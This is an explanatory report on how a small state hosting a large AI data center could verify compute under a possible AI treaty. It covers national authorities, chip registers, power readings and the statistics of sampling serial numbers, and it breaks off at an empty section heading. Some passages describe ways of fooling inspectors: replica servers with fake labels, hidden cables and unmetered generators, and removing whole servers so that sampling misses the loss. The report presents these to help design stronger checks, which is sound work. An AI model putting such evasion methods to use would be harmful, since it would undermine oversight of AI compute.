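# International assistance for states that cannot yet verify AI activity on their territory

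## What verification asks of a host state

Treaties on dangerous technology usually require member states to pass laws, find out what companies on their territory make or store, and open the sites to foreign inspectors. Some governments lack the people or the laws to do this. For decades the organizations behind the chemical weapons and nuclear treaties have helped them with legal advice, courses and visiting experts. If governments ever conclude a treaty on advanced AI, it would raise the same problem in the states where companies place large data centers.

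In Lomara, an invented state of four million people, a foreign company built a data center beside a hydroelectric dam for the cheap power. The data center holds 20,000 AI accelerators, chips made for the calculations that AI models need, which the company rents to customers in other countries. The energy ministry knows how much electricity the site draws, and customs officers have a record of the shipments. But nobody in the government knows whose models run there or whether a customer is training a new one, and no official has the legal power to go in and find out.

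If Lomara joins a treaty that requires notice before anyone trains a model above an agreed size, it would be bound as the host state, the state on whose territory the data center stands. Lomara would have to answer to the other members for what the company and its customers do there, even though neither signed the treaty.

Verification is how the members of an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), an Oxford report, examines how well it could work for AI. In the report's terms, a state that sets out to show its good conduct is the Prover, and a state that examines the evidence is the Verifier. Under some agreements, each member has to be both. A Verifier can learn some things without asking anyone. For example, satellites can pick out a new building and its power lines. But they can't show the calculations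 inside, so the other members depend on the Prover's cooperation. This is a problem for Lomara, which is the Prover but holds almost none of the evidence.

### What a count of chips can show

Compute is the amount of calculation done or available. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one sum or product of two numbers, and rate a machine by its FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100, an accelerator that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training. If Lomara's 20,000 chips are of that class, the site's theoretical peak is 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Real workloads reach only part of that peak. At a third of it, the site would do about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP in a day, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole site for a little under six months.

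Training produces a model by processing a huge body of data and repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers that make up the model. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. A treaty might restrict only training, or set different rules for each. But the same accelerator chips can do both, so an inspector who counts them learns how much the site could compute, not what it has computed.

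One option is to change the chips. More than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026 that governments require "inference-only" accelerators, which could run existing models but would be of little practical use for training new ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the Berkeley academics behind the plan, explained it in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The plan would stop, for perhaps ten years, the production of chips that can train frontier models. It appears in a working paper, and no government has adopted it.

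Another way is to install checking equipment in existing data centers. Harack and colleagues sketch a scheme in which narrow-purpose devices in each data center would work with a separate data center that both sides have inspected and trust, and that could examine sensitive records without exposing them. In July 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. It isn't clear that this effort has begun. A year later, Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) still described a small group of engineers working on the technology.

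Inspectors on site could make up for some of the missing devices. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher (2024) acknowledges that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but argues that more access, such as physical inspection of data centers, can often replace them if governments want it enough. This helps host states but also adds to their work, because every device that inspectors replace means more visits, which someone in Lomara has to make possible. Small states can't count on being exempt, either. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to spread one training run over many sites with little loss, in which case the rules would have to cover small data centers too.

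### What a national authority does

The national authority is the government body that a treaty requires each member to set up for this work. It is the intermediary between domestic companies and the international inspectorate, which is the treaty organization's own staff. No state has set one up for an AI treaty, so this section proposes that Lomara's authority do what such bodies do under the chemical weapons treaty.

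A state starts by making declarations, which are formal statements of its facilities, materials or activities. Lomara's authority would need the company to report how many accelerators it has, what type they are, who owns them and perhaps who rents them. The authority would put the report into the treaty's format and send it to the inspectorate in the state's name. In a country with a large industry, this work is continuous. An Indian legal document in the database Indian Kanoon describes data that officials must keep gathering, by set deadlines, from industrial units across the country. Botswana's statute, in Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)*, has a separate section on declarations for each class of listed chemical and another on declarations by the Authority.

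A declaration that nobody in the host state has checked only repeats what the company reported. The national authority can compare it with information that other offices already hold. An H100-class chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 20,000 of them should draw about 28 megawatts. If the energy ministry's meter shows 45 megawatts, somebody ought to visit the site before the declaration goes out. Lomara would rather find that discrepancy itself than have a foreign inspector find it.

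When inspectors come, the authority has to get them visas and the right of entry, take them to the site, escort them and settle disputes about what they may see, since both the company and its customers will have secrets to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for routine inspections of declared sites and for challenge inspections, which can take place at short notice and at any location. An authority that takes days to answer messages could not handle a challenge inspection.

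Enforcement makes the rest possible. Lomara needs a law that makes it an offence for the company to refuse to report or to send in a false number, and an official with the power to enforce it. Botswana's act provides for inspectors, entry and search, and the seizure and forfeiture of weapons. It also gives police officers the powers of inspectors in certain circumstances, which is sensible for a government that cannot pay for many inspectors.

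For some tasks, and for a time, the international inspectorate could perhaps deal directly with the company and leave out Lomara's government. A willing company could send its figures straight to the inspectorate. If the company is unwilling, the inspectorate needs the government, because only Lomara can make it a crime on its soil to shut out an inspector, and Lomara is the party in breach if inspectors are kept out.

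### The chemical and the nuclear model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Because many poisons and their ingredients have legitimate uses, the Convention also has to cover ordinary industry. It lists chemicals in three schedules, based on their toxicity, their history in warfare and their commercial use, as India's National Authority (NACWC) explains in *Fundamental Provisions*. Plants that handle these chemicals are subject to verification, as are some that make unlisted organic chemicals. According to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, the state applies control and reporting rules to the plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects them.

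Article VI of the Convention requires a state to make sure that toxic chemicals on its territory serve only peaceful purposes. According to *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London non-profit that advises governments on treaty law, this means the state has to regulate and oversee the activities concerned. Article VII requires it to write the Convention's bans into its own criminal law, tell the OPCW what it has done, and designate a National Authority as its OPCW contact point. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) calls implementation by all member states critically important for the treaty's success. The organization therefore expects seven legal provisions, or initial measures, even of members with no chemical industry to declare, though many members still lack the full set. A clause in the OPCW's *National Implementation Measures (Article VII)* (2015)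 makes the organization's staff responsible for giving member states technical assistance in carrying out the Convention.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meant to show that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each of these other members must run a state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC). Operators record what they hold, receive and send out, and the state reports the balance to the IAEA. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras in the halls. The IAEA also runs programmes for states with weak systems, including COMPASS, which dates from 2020.

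Neither the nuclear nor the chemical inspection model fits AI as it stands. Accelerators are a little like nuclear material, because officials can count them, tag them and follow them from the port to the rack. But while a kilogram of plutonium is still there at the next inspection, the computation that Lomara's data center did last March left nothing behind except whatever logs the operator chose to keep. The chemical treaty is a closer match for computation, since its inspectors also visit plants that could make a forbidden product or a harmless one with much the same equipment. Those inspectors can take samples, though, and Harack and colleagues think an agreed equivalent for computation is still some years off.

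### What exists for AI in December 2026

No treaty obliges a state to declare its AI data centers or open them to international inspectors. The Council of Europe opened a legally binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the parties report to one another without inspectors.

The United States and China are still at the stage of talks. In September 2026 they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, and on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*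 (2026). President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese side spoke of more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Another meeting was planned for mid-December in Miami.

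War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the September arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps by which rivals try to avoid misreading each other, such as the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963. The article is doubtful about going further, because cheating on AI would be hard to detect and neither power wants to disclose its capabilities. At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

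The United Nations is still discussing the subject. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports calls there for more computing power, skills and institutional capacity in developing countries. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and a UN scientific panel publishes assessments. On 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI and development by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN count relayed in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), which relies on a Russian outlet, gives 42 abstentions and adds that the full Assembly was to take up the text in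 December. The draft leaves out military uses and deals with who discusses AI and who gets access to it. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue, a small expense compared with an inspection system.

International talks on autonomous weapons are separate and slow. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that on 21 November the members of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons gave government experts two years to draw up an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding. It would cover weapons, not data centers.

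The rules that do reach into other countries' data centers are American export controls. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened them to cover data centers abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, describes a planned rule that would require exporters and operators to check who owns their customers and give existing operators 90 days to get a license. It would apply above the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips, and Lomara's hall has about 27 times that many. If the hall's operator could serve Chinese customers, the US government might soon know more about the tenants than Lomara's government does. But this is one state's law, and it gives Lomara no duty to obtain the information and no right to it.

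Harack and colleagues argue that work on verification now widens the choice of agreements that governments can make later. The argument has some force for host states, since an authority needs a law, a budget and trained staff before it can receive its first inspector, and much of its work, such as keeping a register of accelerators, hardly depends on which rules a treaty adopts. There is also a fair case for waiting until a treaty is in sight, because money spent on an authority in Lomara could be wasted, or its staff could be trained for the wrong rules. In December 2026 Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, still wrote of an American push for an AI treaty with China as something that might never come.

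Can outside help give a state like Lomara a working authority, and can Lomara keep it running after the helpers leave? The OPCW and the IAEA have long experience helping states set up such authorities. Keeping one running may be harder for AI than for chemistry, because data center operators would like to hire the officials who have learned to read their records.

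## Finding the states that host large AI data centers without an AI regulator

An organization that wanted to help states like Lomara would first need to identify them. It would have to find out which countries host a lot of AI compute and whether any official there has the right to enter the data centers. Where nobody has that right, it would also have to judge whether the government lacks the means, such as money to pay inspectors, or doesn't want inspections, because these are different problems.

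### Where the compute is

The most detailed public count of large AI data centers is a database kept by Epoch AI, a research institute. It covers 99 sites, most of them in the United States, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW). Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 GW, over 700 times what Lomara's data center should draw.

Epoch AI's staff usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news story or another database, and then look for it on satellite images. A modern AI data center has cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby, a combination seldom found at a warehouse. The staff use the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that the power of the equipment inside and a probable number of chips. According to Epoch AI's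 *Methodology*, about four in five of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes such images as one way of monitoring future AI agreements.

Epoch estimates that its database holds 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. It says it may miss many sites under 100 megawatts (MW), and Lomara's would draw about 28 MW. Some standard Amazon buildings have no visible cooling equipment, so the method doesn't work on them. Permits help where local governments put them online, but many don't. China is a large gap. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, only three of the 86 sites in an earlier edition were Chinese. States with no office watching their data centers probably publish little about them, so the count is likely to be weakest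 in the countries that most need to be on the list.

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 27,000 pieces of written public evidence about 9,946 data centers of all kinds. It uses a statistical model to identify those that companies had probably built for AI. It estimates AI-oriented capacity at 13.8 GW in 2024, two thirds of it in the United States. It projects 48.5 GW in 2030 from published expansion plans, with 93% in the ten largest national markets. All other countries would share about 3.4 GW, enough for some 120 sites of Lomara's size.

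The true figure for the smaller hosts may well be higher, because Xie and colleagues left sites unresolved where the evidence was too thin. Their projection also gives China only 2.5 GW in 2030, about 5% of the world total, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that China had around 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. The two measures differ, but thin public records on China probably explain part of the gap, and similarly thin records would lead to undercounts in other countries.

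*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of the Oxford Internet Institute, surveys the regions where the largest cloud companies offer service and sorts countries by the AI chips customers can rent there. Some countries have chips suited to training, some have chips better suited to running finished models, and some have neither. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, a later study by the same researchers found specialized AI data centers in only 32 countries, while more than 150 have virtually no computing power for training modern models.

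Those 32 countries are a sensible place to start, but a census of public clouds leaves out university machines and data centers that a company builds for itself or rents entirely to one customer. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) counts scientific supercomputers, private clusters and cloud regions separately, and anyone drawing up the list would have to do the same.

A count by country also doesn't show who controls the chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers 775 data center projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The US government may therefore have legal authority over these operators that the host state lacks.

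### Announced, expected and running

Press releases give much larger numbers than satellite images do. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus near Abu Dhabi. At full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The first part is Stargate UAE, a cluster for the American company OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 23 November 2026, listed the site's operating power as zero. Epoch expected 200 MW in December and 1,000 MW in early 2028, but its latest satellite image was a year old.

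After Iran named the campus as a target, the UAE has since begun replacing it with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to Reuters reporting cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Zanon adds that some will be underground. This may protect well against missiles, but inspectors would have more sites to visit and less would be visible in satellite images.

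Even a data center's listing as operational can be partly a guess. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* lists a campus in Johor, Malaysia, as having 473 MW of operational IT power and computing capacity equal to 584,000 H100 chips, about 29 times Lomara's. An earlier edition of Epoch's database ranked it fifth in the world by power. But 233 MW of that power is in four buildings that still looked unfinished in April 2026. Epoch assumed they would take three months to finish and three more to start up, so it counted them as running from October. Epoch also doesn't know who owns the chips.

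A megawatt is also a poor unit for a treaty threshold. The Johor campus had about 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2024 and about 1,230 by October 2026, and Epoch's projection for Stargate UAE comes to about 2,020 in 2028. A limit written in megawatts would therefore allow about three times as much compute in 2028 as in 2024. Megawatts are still useful for a first search, because electricity companies have to know about any large new customer. A cheap way to find the sites that Epoch misses would be to ask every grid operator for its connections above a threshold, for example 10 MW. For AI, this is only a proposal, and it would miss sites that generate all their own power.

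### Who may enter the building

In this section, an AI regulator is an office that can require a data center operator to report what it has and can send someone to check. A state can have an AI law without having such a regulator, because most AI laws cover how people use AI systems, for example in hiring or to make faked videos, and do not give anyone the right to count chips. Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024 that would put the data protection authority in charge of coordinating oversight, but the authority would need further powers before it could act as a treaty's national authority.

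The table covers six host states. Each legal entry gives the date of the step it describes. Governments may have acted since then, so anyone using the entries should confirm them with each government.

| Host | Operating | Planned or under construction | Owner or operator | AI law or policy | Office nearest to the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 0 MW at Stargate UAE, November 2026 (Epoch AI) | 200 MW expected December 2026; 1,000 MW early 2028 | Chips probably belong to G42, an Abu Dhabi company | Charter of AI principles, 2024 | No inspecting body for compute identified |
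| Saudi Arabia | Not established; first 14 MW of a new Nvidia order due late 2026 (Arab News) | 100 MW under construction at Oxagon, 360 MW planned there | Humain, which the sovereign wealth fund owns | Draft Global AI Hub Law, April 2025 | Communications commission, which registers cloud providers |
| Malaysia | 473 MW at DayOne Nusajaya, partly inferred (Epoch AI) | AI electricity use to grow 8.1-fold, 2024–2030 (Xie and colleagues) | DayOne; chip owner unknown | Voluntary guidelines, 2024; a bill in preparation in 2025 | Data Centre Task Force, which approves new sites |
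| India | Not established | AI electricity use to grow 9.7-fold, 2024–2030 (Xie and colleagues) | Indian and foreign companies | Guidelines of November 2025, with no separate AI law planned for the time being | CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency |
| Kenya | Not established | 100 MW first phase, announced May 2024 | Microsoft and G42 | National strategy, March 2025 | Data Protection Commissioner |
| Kazakhstan | A state supercomputer, opened July 2025; power not established | Not established | The state | AI law signed November 2025 | Ministry of AI and Digital Development |

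India may be the closest of these six to what a treaty would need, although it has no AI law. Since 2022 CERT-In has required data centers and cloud companies to record who their customers are, how long they rent and for what purpose. The companies must keep the records for five years and hand over information on request. The agency wanted the records to investigate cyberattacks. An AI authority in Lomara would need almost the same register, with the number of accelerators added.

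Malaysia checks data centers before construction. According to TechNode Global, Empyrion Digital, a Singapore developer, needed approval from the Data Centre Task Force and an electricity supply agreement for its Johor campus, and was one of the few to get both despite a national moratorium on new data centers. This gives the government strong leverage over new sites, because it could make regular reporting a condition of the power connection. It is too late to do this for sites already running. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* quotes an industry analyst who says that Johor reached more than 900 MW of data center capacity of all kinds in about three years. It isn't clear that the task force can send anyone into a finished building to look at the chips.

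In the Gulf, data center owners often have close ties to the state. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which plans about 3 GW by 2030, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Such a government can easily get access to the data centers. But other treaty members would have reason to doubt a government's declaration that it had checked its own company, and would probably want more visits from foreign inspectors.

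Knowing who owns a data center may not be enough either. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* describes a preliminary deal at the Oxagon site, which Humain is developing with DataVolt. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, would take up to 50 MW there to serve its own customers around the world. If the Saudi declaration named only Humain, it would leave out both the company running the chips and the customers training models on them. The draft Global AI Hub Law, which the Saudi communications commission published for comment in April 2025, could make verification harder. It would let a foreign government keep a data center in the kingdom under that government's own law. Unless the final text made an exception for treaty inspections, Saudi Arabia could be responsible for a data center that its own officials had no right to enter.

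### Can't or won't

None of these hosts is breaking a rule yet. But an assistance programme would have to guess how they would behave under a treaty, and scholars have argued for decades over why states fail to comply with international agreements they have signed.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually keep their agreements. Governments choose which treaties to join and help to write them, and once officials have a rule, following it is easier than working out each time whether a breach would benefit them. When states do fall short, the usual reasons are vague treaty language, a lack of money or skilled people, and the years it takes to change an economy. Deliberate violations are rare. The Chayeses therefore saw little value in sanctions, which cost a lot and are seldom used. They preferred clearer rules, open reporting, ways to settle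 disputes, and technical help.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered them in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They agreed that compliance was generally good, but argued that this was because most treaties ask states to do little that they wouldn't have done anyway. They called the difference between what a treaty requires and what a state would do without it the depth of cooperation. A deeper treaty brings larger gains if everyone complies, but it also increases the gain from cheating, so members need a stronger threat to deter it. Good compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that deep ones can work without punishment.

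Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting the number of chips in the data center costs Lomara's government $500,000 a year and drives away no customers. Training and a grant would probably be enough to get Lomara to report. Now suppose the treaty also requires Lomara to turn away any customer who won't say what it is training, and that this loses the country $10 million a year in electricity sales and tax. If the other members have a one-in-four chance of noticing a breach in a given year, being caught would have to cost Lomara more than $40 million for compliance to make financial sense, and courses for inspectors don't change that. The Chayeses would reply that governments rarely calculate like this and that a small country has other reasons to keep its word, such as its standing with lenders and trading partners. That may be true of Lomara, but I would not want a treaty to depend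 on it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some evidence for the Chayeses' view. The initial measures that many OPCW members still lack cost little, and a country without a chemical industry gains nothing by failing to adopt them. The gap could come from a short-staffed justice ministry or a parliament with more urgent business, but not from a temptation to cheat.

Russia's trouble with ozone-destroying chemicals fits neither account neatly. In 1995 its government told the other members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out these chemicals, that it couldn't stop production by the deadline. Russia really was short of money, but its factories were also earning from exports. The other members agreed to more time and outside funding, but tied the money to progress and restricted the exports. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000.

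It is harder to tell why rich host states have no AI regulator. The UAE runs four nuclear power reactors at Barakah, and its nuclear regulator accounts for the fuel and works with IAEA inspectors. A country that can do this could surely set up an office to count AI accelerators, so the absence of one looks like a choice. The reasons may be innocent, since such an office would have no agreed international rule to apply, the sort of unclear obligation the Chayeses had in mind, and hardly anyone has experience inspecting AI compute. But the Gulf states are also competing for data center tenants, who may prefer a host that asks few questions. Nobody can tell these explanations apart until a treaty sets a clear duty and a deadline.

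Poor hosts can be unwilling to verify AI activity too. The $10 million in the Lomara example would matter far more to Lomara than to the UAE. A government that prefers not to know what happens in a data center can also leave the responsible office without a budget and blame a lack of money.

### Sorting the hosts

Under the rule proposed here, a state with no large AI data center running or under construction would need only a model law and a contact person in the inspectorate for now. Kenya would be in this position until construction of its announced site is well under way. Announced capacity should put a state on a watch list, since Johor's campus went from cleared land to 473 MW in a little over three years.

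For states that have something to inspect, the next step is to check whether the government already inspects anything difficult, such as nuclear material, chemical plants or aircraft maintenance. If it does, and can pay its staff, it mainly needs skills. This group probably includes Malaysia, which took part in the IAEA's COMPASS programme, India, which has a chemical weapons authority, and Kazakhstan, which has decades of experience with nuclear safeguards. These states need people who can read a data center's records, and perhaps a change in the law to let those people in. A state like Lomara, with no comparable inspection office and a small budget, needs money as well as skills, or it will lose the officials it trains.

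Pressure should be reserved for states that are able to inspect their data centers but fail to do so once a treaty binds them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would be candidates if they joined and then left their sites unchecked, but it would be unfair to treat them that way now. They are easier to pressure than their wealth suggests, because both depend on American approval for their chips and a supplier could make further shipments conditional on inspections.

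The organization could test whether a poor state is willing by making its help depend on small steps that cost almost nothing. Within a year the government would name a responsible official, pay the official's salary itself and send a draft law to parliament. If it did none of this, more training would probably be wasted, and the other members should raise the matter with its ministers. If the draft was merely stuck in parliament, the state should get another year, since elections and crowded agendas delay laws in willing countries too.

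## The tasks and skills of a small authority that verifies AI compute

Suppose the company in Lomara enlarges its data center beside the dam to 100 MW, and a treaty requires the government to declare the site and be accountable for the declaration's accuracy. Lomara has to hire people for this, and first it needs to know what their daily work would be.

The task list in this section is a proposal based on schemes that researchers published mostly in 2025 and 2026, with great powers or American export controls in mind. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven a registry of chip locations, and five reports on how much compute is used. An authority that could do all three would probably be useful under most treaties.

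| Task | Skill | Tools | What Lomara can buy in | What the state must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Register the site | Reading building plans and grid applications | Permit files, satellite images, a visit during construction | Image analysis | The register |
| 2. Record accelerators on arrival | Customs work and stock-keeping | Shipping papers, serial-number lists, a database | Software; an auditor to trace the papers | Customs files and the power to open crates |
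| 3. Check power and cooling | Electrical engineering | Grid meter, equipment data sheets | An engineer for a few days a year | The meter readings |
| 4. Examine serial numbers | Inspection routine, basic knowledge of servers | Scanner, random-number generator | A technician to open servers | The right of entry and the choice of sample |
| 5. Read usage records | Data center operations, statistics | Job logs, bills, a spreadsheet | Auditors | The right to demand the records |
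| 6. Question operators | Interviewing | Staff lists, agreed questions | An interpreter or technical adviser | The questioning and the penalties for lying |
| 7. Protect trade secrets | Information security | Offline computers, a locked reading room | Setting up and testing the system | The list of who may see what |
| 8. Report | Drafting and cross-checking | The treaty's forms | Translation | The signature |

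Lomara could hire almost any of these skills for a few weeks. It must still decide what to check and sign the declaration itself, because the other treaty members would hold it responsible whatever its contractor did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes letting accredited private auditors do most of the checking for the US Commerce Department, which has too few staff, but the accreditation system doesn't exist yet. An auditor hired by the operator also has a reason to keep the operator happy, so Lomara should pick the auditor itself.

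### Before the chips are running

Lomara can find the site without satellites because the company has to apply for a building permit and a power connection. The most useful time to visit is probably during construction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests borrowing an IAEA practice in which inspectors compare a plant's plans with the building as it goes up, so that nobody can add a hidden room. In a data center, a hidden room could hold undeclared accelerators.

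The easiest time to record an accelerator is when it comes through customs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Lomara's customs officers can keep a more complete record of the chips that enter their own country by saving the list of serial numbers from each shipment and opening a few crates to check it. An auditor could then take a random sample of chips and follow the papers from the manufacturer's invoice to the data center's receiving log. Avellar and Grunewald rate this paper trail as weak on its own, because companies can forge documents. Without the list, though, an inspector has little to compare the chips in the racks with.

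The list also needs upkeep. A study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that a supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of its Nvidia accelerators each year because they failed. At that rate, a site with 67,000 chips would replace about 300 a year, or six a week, and the list would be out of date within days unless the company had to report every swap.

### What the electricity meter can tell

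*Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists a system of 200,000 chips that needs about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip including its share of servers and cooling. At that rate, Lomara's 100 MW site would hold about 67,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-class chips, or 1 kW each, which would allow 100,000 chips at the same site. So if the company declares 67,000 chips and the meter reads 100 MW, the site could still hold tens of thousands more. An engineer who knows the exact server model can narrow the range, but even then the meter can reveal only large gaps, such as an undeclared hall, and not a few undeclared racks.

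The engineer should also look for power that bypasses the meter. Baker and colleagues mention hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and suggest comparing the meter readings with the cooling equipment and the heat the building gives off. A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but precise readings for each chip might require manufacturers to change their server designs.

The larger site could train a model much faster than the original hall. If its chips have the same peak speed and achieve 40% of it, the site's real speed is

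67,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 43 days, so the company could finish eight such runs between two annual inspections. Lomara would need to visit more often, read the company's records between visits, or do both.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 40% utilization. Baker and colleagues put real utilization anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it, with about 50% common in training. At 90% the run would take 19 days, and at 1% almost five years. An electricity meter reading isn't enough to determine utilization, because a chip's power draw also depends on its clock speed, its temperature and how much data it moves. Some training programs also repeat calculations to save memory, which uses electricity without advancing the model. The run time depends on the type of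 chip too. With equipment as efficient as Epoch AI's figures for the Johor campus imply, a 100 MW site would finish the run in about 24 days.

### Checking serial numbers by sample

Two inspectors can't check 67,000 serial numbers, but they don't need to. Suppose a share *f* of the declared chips is missing, and the inspectors look for *n* chips that they pick at random from the register. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of finding the chip in its place. The chance that all the checks come out well is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

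P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, 298 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. At five minutes a check, a guess that allows for walking between racks, this takes about 25 hours.

| Share missing | Chips missing out of 67,000 | Checks for a 95% chance | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 5% | 3,350 | 59 | 5 hours |
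| 1% | 670 | 298 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 67 | about 3,000 | 250 hours |

The number of checks depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. Lomara's original hall of 20,000 chips would also take about 25 hours. A country with small data centers therefore doesn't have proportionally less work.

A 1% target seems reasonable for a yearly check, and a quicker visit aimed at 5% would be enough in between. The 670 chips that make up 1% of this site would need almost 12 years on their own for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, they would bring a smuggler about $20 million. And if a hundred sites of this size each lost 1%, the missing chips would fill another site.

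The formula only works if the inspectors choose the chips and the company doesn't learn which ones in advance. The inspectors should also pick each chip from a different server, 298 in all. Servers for H100-class chips commonly hold eight, so reading every chip in 37 servers would cover almost as many chips. But a thief would probably take whole servers, so this would amount to only 37 independent checks, and the chance of noticing a 1% loss would drop from 95% to about 31%.

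Inspectors also have to tell real servers from fake ones. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to fool inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. If Lomara's inspectors missed half of such replicas, the same 298 checks would find a 1% loss only 78% of the time. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of the people who escort inspectors, looking for tampered labels and testing that the equipment works. For stronger proof, inspectors could have a running chip identify itself with the secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer built into it.

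Avellar and Grunewald also propose that the authority demand particular chips by serial number, which the owner must ship to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours. Lomara would then not have to send anyone to the site. But at a 100 MW site, a full sample of 298 chips would roughly double the number of chips replaced in a year, so this method makes more sense for a handful of suspicious chips. An official could also direct a live video tour, telling the company's staff which rack to open next and asking them to hold up a code. AI-generated video makes this less reliable than a visit, but it should be good enough to follow up a small discrepancy.

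Chips might eventually report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond shows that the chip is no more than about 100 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald think this could start within about a year, since engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100 and Nvidia is working on its own. Scher expected it to take two to four years, but Scher worries about governments that could extract a chip's secret key, whereas Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive. Lomara would usually be checking companies, so the earlier date may apply. Nvidia would run the servers in its version, so Lomara would need a right to see the results.

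### Reading the usage records

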